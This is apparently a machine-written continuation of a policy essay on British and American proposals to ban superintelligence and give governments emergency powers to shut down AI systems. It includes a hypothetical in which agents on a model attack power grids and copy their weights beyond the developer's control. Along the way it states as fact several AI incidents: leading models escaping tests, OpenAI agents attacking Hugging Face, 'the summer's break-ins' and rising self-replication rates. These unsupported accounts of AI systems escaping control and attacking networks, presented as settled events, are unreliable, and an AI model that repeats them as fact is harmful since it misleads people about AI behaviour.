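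In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sanders said that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that the United States could do the same again. The precedent shows that rivals can agree, but Reagan negotiated the treaty before dismantling American missiles. The Sanders-Casar bill would begin the American pause at once, whether or not China had agreed to anything.

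Congress could meet this objection by letting the pause lapse after a fixed period unless other countries had adopted similar limits. The sponsors would probably dislike this clause, because it would let China end the American pause by refusing to talk. But it would make the bill easier to defend to people who fear a Chinese lead more than a loss of control over AI.

### The effect on research

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the American bill would outlaw AI systems that people already use. Its best evidence is a press release, reposted by Orlando Advocate, in which the bill's sponsors said that AI models can hack into computers by getting round restrictions and "automate research to build smarter AI". The bill prohibits both. If the sponsors' description is accurate, leading companies would have to alter or withdraw some of their best models as soon as the prohibition took effect.

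Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the magazine's point, because a ban could spare thousands of small models and still cover every leading one. He and Sanders might reply that they intend this, since today's best models have already escaped from tests. That position would be coherent, but they should then say plainly that they are asking Congress to withdraw existing technology as well as prevent a future one.

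The British draft would leave existing models alone but could discourage research in another way. If a scientist discovers that a model has become better at deceiving people, her finding is useful to everyone trying to control AI, but it may also be evidence against her. The draft addresses this problem with its self-reporting scheme and would give whistleblowers a secure channel, as well as immunity if they had acted in good faith. Ministers would write the details of the scheme and the whistleblower protections after the Act had passed, so scientists would have to trust the government for some months.

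The ban on automated research would also cover safety research. Some scientists hope AI systems will help them find ways to control more powerful ones, perhaps by running thousands of experiments that people have no time to supervise. The draft would forbid this if the systems chose their own methods. Supporters can answer that a system able to invent better safety techniques could use the same skill to build a more capable system, and that nobody should trust its work unchecked. An exemption for safety would be easy to abuse, since almost any improvement to an AI system can be described as making it more reliable. Requiring human approval at each stage seems a reasonable compromise, though it would slow the work.

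### The benefits a ban would give up

Casar himself told Roll Call that he was excited about AI's potential to produce "medical breakthroughs". Much of that work could continue under a pause. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps scientists design drugs, needed far less computing power than the American threshold. A pause would hold back general-purpose models that could help with research in many fields, and nobody knows how many cures that would delay.

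The pause has no fixed end date, and creating a regulator can take years. Congress established the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. If a Department of AI took as long, people might die waiting for a new treatment that the pause had delayed. A president could also lengthen the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who wanted weak rules.

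Sanders has answered the charge that he exaggerates the danger by telling reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be a parent or grandparent "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams. This is persuasive if the choice is between a delay of a few years and extinction. It is less persuasive if a narrower law, such as compulsory testing with a power to stop dangerous projects, would remove most of the risk with fewer drawbacks, and neither sponsor has shown that it would not.

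The permanent ban raises a different problem from the pause, because neither it nor the British draft specifies what should happen if scientists learn to control superintelligence. Even Scholz, who supports the American bill, described a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the pause as temporary and the ban as permanent, so a company with a convincing proof of safety would have to ask Congress to change the law. Congress may be the right place for that decision. The industry could capture a regulator, whereas legislators who voted to permit superintelligence would at least have to take responsibility for it in public.

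## Emergency powers to shut down AI systems

Besides bans on building superintelligence, legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems that are already running. Supporting such a power requires less conviction about superintelligence than supporting a ban, because the power would be just as useful against a runaway hacking agent. Whether it would work depends on details such as how early a minister can act, how much proof the law requires and which computers a shutdown order can cover.

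### The British "last-resort" powers

In May 2026, Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres and AI systems in an emergency. He told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", according to ControlAI. When the bill reached the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed their own version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their clause would require the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions were met.

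1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network, such as one that supports an essential service.
2. An AI system caused this or contributed to it, whether it was acting alone or on someone's instructions.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

The clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American state laws, it sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money. The looser wording suits an emergency, when a minister could not count casualties before acting, but it gives a court less to check afterwards.

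The first condition is met only if the AI system has already compromised a network. Sobel's version, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), contains the same condition. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said that the amendment would also help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, Computer Weekly reported. But as the amendment is worded, ministers could not use the power against an alarming project until its system had compromised a network. They might argue that a model that had escaped its test environment had compromised the data centre's own network.

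Sobel's version covers AI "used or deployed by a data centre". This wording is odd because data centres mostly rent their machines to the companies that deploy the AI. Clement-Jones and Kidron's version also covers any AI system available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services, wherever it runs.

Both versions give the decision to "the Secretary of State", which in British statutes means any minister of that rank, so the home secretary or the defence secretary could give the order. This flexibility has already proved useful, because the department that introduced the bill no longer exists and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken it over, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. However, officials would need to know before an emergency which minister would give the order.

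If Parliament passed the Lords clause, ministers would still have to make regulations before the power existed. The regulations would require data centre operators and AI providers to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. Anyone who broke these rules could go to prison for up to two years. The regulations would not have to cover disobeying the shutdown order itself, though ministers could add it.

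The clause sets no time limit on a shutdown. A data centre could reopen only after its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another, so it might stay closed for months if the operator could not find the fault. A precedent in aviation is the American regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which began with an emergency order in March 2019 and lasted until November 2020.

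Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to send Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would get a vote that could end the shutdown.

The Lords text also gives the courts a smaller role than Computer Weekly's coverage suggests. Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Under the Lords text, the High Court could cancel the minister's requirements or order compensation, but only for a separate set of powers, which let the minister close premises or turn off systems when someone may be breaking the rules on equipment and exercises. The text also cites the wrong subsection. A company could still challenge the main order through judicial review, the ordinary procedure for testing whether a minister acted lawfully, but it would rarely get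 compensation that way.

### Why ministers refused

TechRadar reported that ministers rejected the Lords proposal because, they said, Britain cannot simply turn AI off. This is true of AI as a whole, but Clement-Jones wanted to turn off particular systems. The objection is stronger for a single foreign model, because British ministers control neither the company nor most of its computers. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a related complaint that British firms would still depend too heavily on foreign technology.

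MPs had already voted by 255 to 77 on 16 June against requiring the government to publish a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The government may also have less need for a kill switch than has been argued, because Part 4 of its bill would let ministers give directions to regulated organisations for national security purposes. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told peers in July that data centres above certain thresholds would count as essential services, so they would be covered. Ministers could probably use this power to order a data centre to disconnect a group of servers. If so, Sobel and the government disagree more about whether to install shutdown equipment and practise using it than about whether ministers should be able to shut down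 a British data centre.

### The government's own clause

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

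A week later the government addressed part of that criticism. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the new clause to 19 October and says it is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

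The government's clause would create a power to investigate, and an investigation usually starts after the damage. The power would be similar to that of British aviation accident investigators, who find out why an aircraft crashed, while a separate regulator can ground other aircraft. This would be an improvement, because ministers now depend on what companies choose to tell them, but it would not stop an attack in progress.

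It is also unclear which incidents the clause covers. Miller recounts that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Companies will not know their exact duties until ministers have consulted the industry and made further regulations.

The clause's reach abroad depends on who counts as a "critical supplier" under the bill. Smith argues that an American developer might become one if an energy company used its model. The test is narrower than that suggests, because it covers only suppliers whose failure would significantly affect the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society. The government's examples include companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. A developer whose model balanced the electricity grid could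 well qualify, but one whose model only drafted press releases should not.

Enforcement would also be uneven. An American company with a London office and British customers could lose a lot by ignoring a British regulator, but a foreign laboratory that owns nothing in Britain and publishes its model weights for anyone to download could lose very little.

Smith worries that companies will respond to the clause by withholding their best models from the UK. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Those figures predate the clause, so they show only that companies already treat the three markets differently. Ministers still have reason to care, because British defenders need the newest models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

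The AI clause is one of 64 government amendments. Lord Holmes told peers that other amendments would let ministers set up a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. Such a scheme could keep a risky foreign system out of essential services, which is easier than removing it in a crisis.

The Lords added the government's AI clause in the autumn, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. The bill was still before Parliament on 4 December, with another government amendment still to come.

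### Powers for the AI Security Institute

A minister deciding whether to shut down a model needs advice from people who already know how it behaves. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of those people. Lord Tarassenko cited the summer's break-ins when he proposed three amendments to give the institute statutory powers.

Kidron went further in a clause on "red lines". Under her proposal, AISI would have to assess and approve any AI product that counted as a "relevant digital service" before a company could offer it in Britain. The developer would have to demonstrate that the product was not capable of, for example:

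- evading human oversight or resisting shutdown
- copying or improving itself in ways that put data at risk
- carrying out or substantially accelerating sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure
- helping terrorists or hostile states with such attacks.

This would be a licensing system that takes effect earlier than any kill switch. Nobody can prove that a model is incapable of something, because a cleverer tester may find a way to make it succeed. A model that writes good software will probably also help a skilled attacker work faster. If applied literally, the clause could keep most leading models off the British market, so AISI would need a standard such as "no sign of this ability after a specified set of tests".

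Better incident reporting would help without banning anything. PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to pause frontier AI development, told MPs in January that companies would report incidents by their effects, such as the number of users who lost a service. Officials could then miss that the same model had failed in the same strange way at a hospital and a water company. The group wanted the national cyber incident team to send AISI the technical details of AI-related incidents within 72 hours. This would cost little and give AISI evidence that it now gets only by chance or when others volunteer it.

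British law cannot guarantee access to American models. AISI had resumed testing them by October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But if the White House withdrew access again, a minister might have to decide whether to shut down a model that no British official had examined.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep a means of shutting down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order them to use it. The British proposals concentrate on data centres instead. Directing the order at developers is a considerable advantage, because a developer can stop every copy it controls, in any building or country.

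The secretary already has a similar power over the federal government's own computers. In December 2020, after Russian hackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds network software, the department ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products at once. Thousands of private companies used the same software, but the department could only advise them to disconnect it. Lieu and Moran would give the secretary the power to order private companies to shut down AI systems.

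A shutdown requirement is harder to apply to openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. If Congress applied the requirement strictly, it would in effect ban companies from releasing model weights.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require frontier developers to undergo audits and report incidents. If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the government could order its developer to suspend it.

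Routine duties such as audits and incident reporting would make the emergency power easier to use. With an earlier audit report and a list of incidents since then, an official could check the developer's account of an emergency instead of having to trust it. The audits would help most if auditors examined the model and tested its shutdown procedure. A compliance check like the one Illinois will require would give an official little information about how to stop the model.

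How early officials can act depends on how the law defines "imminent". If it means that disaster is hours away, they will usually act too late. American mining law has a better definition. Under the Mine Act of 1977, an inspector can order miners out of an area if there is an imminent danger, which the Act defines as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm before anyone can fix it. The test compares how soon the harm might come with how long the repair would take.

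Suppose auditors find that a model due for release in two weeks sometimes copies itself to outside computers, and its developer needs six weeks to fix the fault. Under the mining definition, the danger could be imminent even though no serious harm is expected right away, because the model would be in public use a month before the fix was ready. The British last-resort clause would not cover this case, since the model has not yet compromised any network.

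A company could normally challenge a federal order in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge could suspend the order while the case continued. Suspending an emergency shutdown order might let a wrongly accused company resume operating within days, but a judge with no technical training might also allow a dangerous model to be switched back on. Congress could reduce that risk by sending challenges to one court with its own expert advisers.

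Both American bills were still pending in early December, and Trahan's rewrite may change the wording of the suspension power.

### Existing emergency law

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives the British government a very broad emergency power to make temporary regulations with almost the same force as an Act of Parliament. A large AI attack on electricity, money, communications or health services would qualify as an emergency, whether or not anyone intended it.

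| | Last-resort clause in the Lords | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI has helped to compromise a network and the result poses a catastrophic risk | An emergency has begun or is about to, and existing laws may be too slow or too weak |
| Who decides | A secretary of state | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay |
| Evidence | Reasonable grounds to believe | The decision-maker must be satisfied that the conditions are met |
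| Possible orders | Shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems | Almost anything urgent and proportionate, including seizing or destroying property |
| Duration | Until the operator has reported and acted to prevent a repeat | 30 days at most, though ministers can make new regulations |
| Parliament | Report within seven days, then a debate | Regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them |
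| Courts | Judicial review, with a right to High Court relief against some enforcement action | Judicial review, including on human rights grounds |

The older Act is better in two respects. Ministers can use it before the harm begins, and Parliament can end the regulations by not approving them. This weakens the claim that Britain has no legal way to shut down a dangerous data centre.

The weakness of Part 2 is that ministers would have to draft regulations during the crisis and could not require anyone to install a shutdown switch in advance. PauseAI UK made the same point about the cyber bill, telling MPs that it did not require the technical means of disabling an AI system to exist before they were needed. The penalties are also light, since emergency regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. No government has ever used Part 2, even during Covid-19,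 so ministers might hesitate for hours when they needed to act quickly.

American emergency powers are scattered across several laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block dealings in foreign-owned property, but the threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States. The act would therefore be easier to use against a dangerous Chinese model than against one built in San Francisco. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. Government lawyers might argue that a data centre is such a facility, but Congress added that power in 1942 with telephones and telegraphs in mind.

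A president who ordered an American company to shut down a model would want a statute authorizing the order. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without an Act of Congress. Export controls are only a partial substitute for such a statute. After the commerce secretary's June letter, Anthropic took two models offline for everybody, which went further than the letter required.

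### A model in two countries

Suppose an American company runs 10,000 copies of a model, 3,000 in a data centre near London and the rest in Virginia and Finland. Several British hospitals use the model to schedule operations. Late on a Saturday night, agents running on the model start breaking into the control systems of British electricity companies, though nobody told them to.

The first difficulty is finding out what has happened. The cyber bill gives companies 24 hours to send an initial report of a serious incident, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. This scenario assumes that the electricity companies are much faster and trace some of the traffic to the London site by three in the morning.

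The minister could close the whole data centre, but that would also cut off every other business with computers there. Stopping only the model would do less harm, but the data centre's operator may not know which machines are running it, because the operator often cannot see what customers do on the machines they rent. The minister would therefore need the American company's help within minutes, which is why the Lords clause includes secure channels and exercises.

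Turning off the 3,000 copies of the AI system in London may not reduce the total for long. Cloud software is designed to restart interrupted work elsewhere, so unless the company disables that feature, replacements could soon be running in Virginia. Even if the company disables it, 7,000 copies remain abroad, and they can reach British networks as easily as the London copies could.

Britain would then need help from other governments. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the US homeland security secretary could order the company to stop all 10,000 copies, including those in Finland. Without the Act, American officials would have to rely on persuasion or on a law written for another purpose. The European Commission can restrict a model on the EU market, but its procedures were designed for products and may be too slow for an emergency on a Sunday morning. Britain could also block traffic from the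 company's known addresses, but this would cut off the hospitals too, and the agents might evade the block by using other computers they had broken into.

Sharing evidence with these partners would be straightforward. Telecompaper reports that the government plans to restrict international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. If a third of the copies were running in Singapore or Japan, officials might need another legal route to send the technical details.

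In the worst version of the scenario, the model has copied its weights to computers that the company doesn't control. An order to the company would not shut down those copies, and officials might not know where they were. PauseAI UK cites AISI tests in which models' success rate at self-replication rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. Surviving on the open internet while engineers hunt for the copies would be harder than passing these tests, but the trend suggests that a shutdown power will become less reliable the longer legislators take to create one.

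So ministers are right that a British switch could not end such an attack alone, but it could still be worth having. If closing the London copies slowed the attack for an hour, the electricity companies could use that time to disconnect their control systems from the internet. Most of the remaining benefit depends on Britain and the United States agreeing in advance who calls whom, which neither country needs a new statute to do.

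### Hospitals and other users

A sudden shutdown can harm the people it is meant to protect. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disabled computers across the NHS, and the National Audit Office estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. A minister who ordered the closure of a data centre that hospitals rely on could cause similar disruption.

PauseAI UK also warns that if a hospital has no other way of working, its managers have a strong reason to keep a compromised system running. The group therefore wanted the law to require a fallback, such as older software or trained staff who can take over. The Lords clause includes exercises for data centre operators and AI providers but no fallback for their customers, so it would prepare those companies for a shutdown better than the services that rely on them. Adding hospitals and power companies to the exercises would cost little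 and would show ministers which services they could not safely interrupt.

### A switch that attackers could use

Any channel that lets a minister close every large data centre in Britain would interest hostile states. An attacker who took control of it, or forged a convincing order, could cause a national emergency with no AI involved. A single button is therefore probably the wrong design, although Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity security, told Infosecurity Magazine that everyone wants "a 'big red button'" for rogue agents.

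Engineers can make the mechanism harder to abuse by making it less automatic. A coded message could go to staff at each site, who would call back on a separate line, confirm the order with two named officials and then cut the power by hand. This might add ten minutes, a delay that matters against agents that act in seconds but is short compared with the hours investigators would probably need to identify the model.

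An attacker such as a hostile state could also provoke a shutdown without access to the shutdown mechanism, by making its own hacking look like the work of a runaway model so that ministers close a data centre that was working properly. The third condition in the Lords clause offers some protection, since a minister must look for a catastrophic risk as well as signs of AI. The best defence is technical staff who can tell a hack from a runaway model, which is another reason to strengthen AISI.

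### Abuse by ministers

Governments have shut down networks for bad reasons. In January 2011 the Egyptian authorities ordered telephone and internet companies to cut services during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. A British government is much less likely to do this, but the Lords definition of an AI system covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a minister who disliked a social media company could claim that its recommendation system was contributing to an emergency. More plausibly, a minister might threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated argument with a developer.

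The safeguards that supporters of the clause can cite, the report to Parliament and the role of the High Court, both come after the order. Winning a judgment six months later may be of little use to a company that has already lost its customers. Parliament could borrow a stronger safeguard from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs phone tapping. Under that Act, a minister who approves an urgent interception warrant must get a senior judge's agreement within three working days, or the warrant lapses. The same rule would let a minister shut down a model at once but not keep it off for long without a judge's approval. A fixed time limit, such as the 30 days in the Civil Contingencies Act, would then require ministers to justify any extension.

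### Who sees the secret evidence

The evidence for a shutdown may come from intelligence that ministers refuse to publish. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a British judge can hear sensitive material in private while a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the interests of the company, which cannot see it. After reading the material, the advocate can hardly communicate with the company about the case. This is a serious handicap in a technical dispute, because the company's engineers may be the only people who could spot a mistake in the government's account of their model. Special advocates in these cases would need independent AI experts with the same clearance.

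Parliament's access is less certain. During the Commons committee stage of the cyber bill, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some mechanism to scrutinise national security directions even after ministers had redacted them. The minister answered "Yes". Two weeks later, after the committee had received a letter, Spencer raised the exchange again in a point of order, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). That he raised it again suggests the arrangement was not settled.

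The Intelligence and Security Committee is the obvious candidate to review shutdown orders, because its members come from both Houses and can read classified material. Its main job is to oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so it would not automatically see a digital minister's direction to a data centre. If the bill required ministers to send the committee every shutdown order, unredacted and with the supporting evidence, within a few days, some people outside the government could judge whether the emergency had been real.
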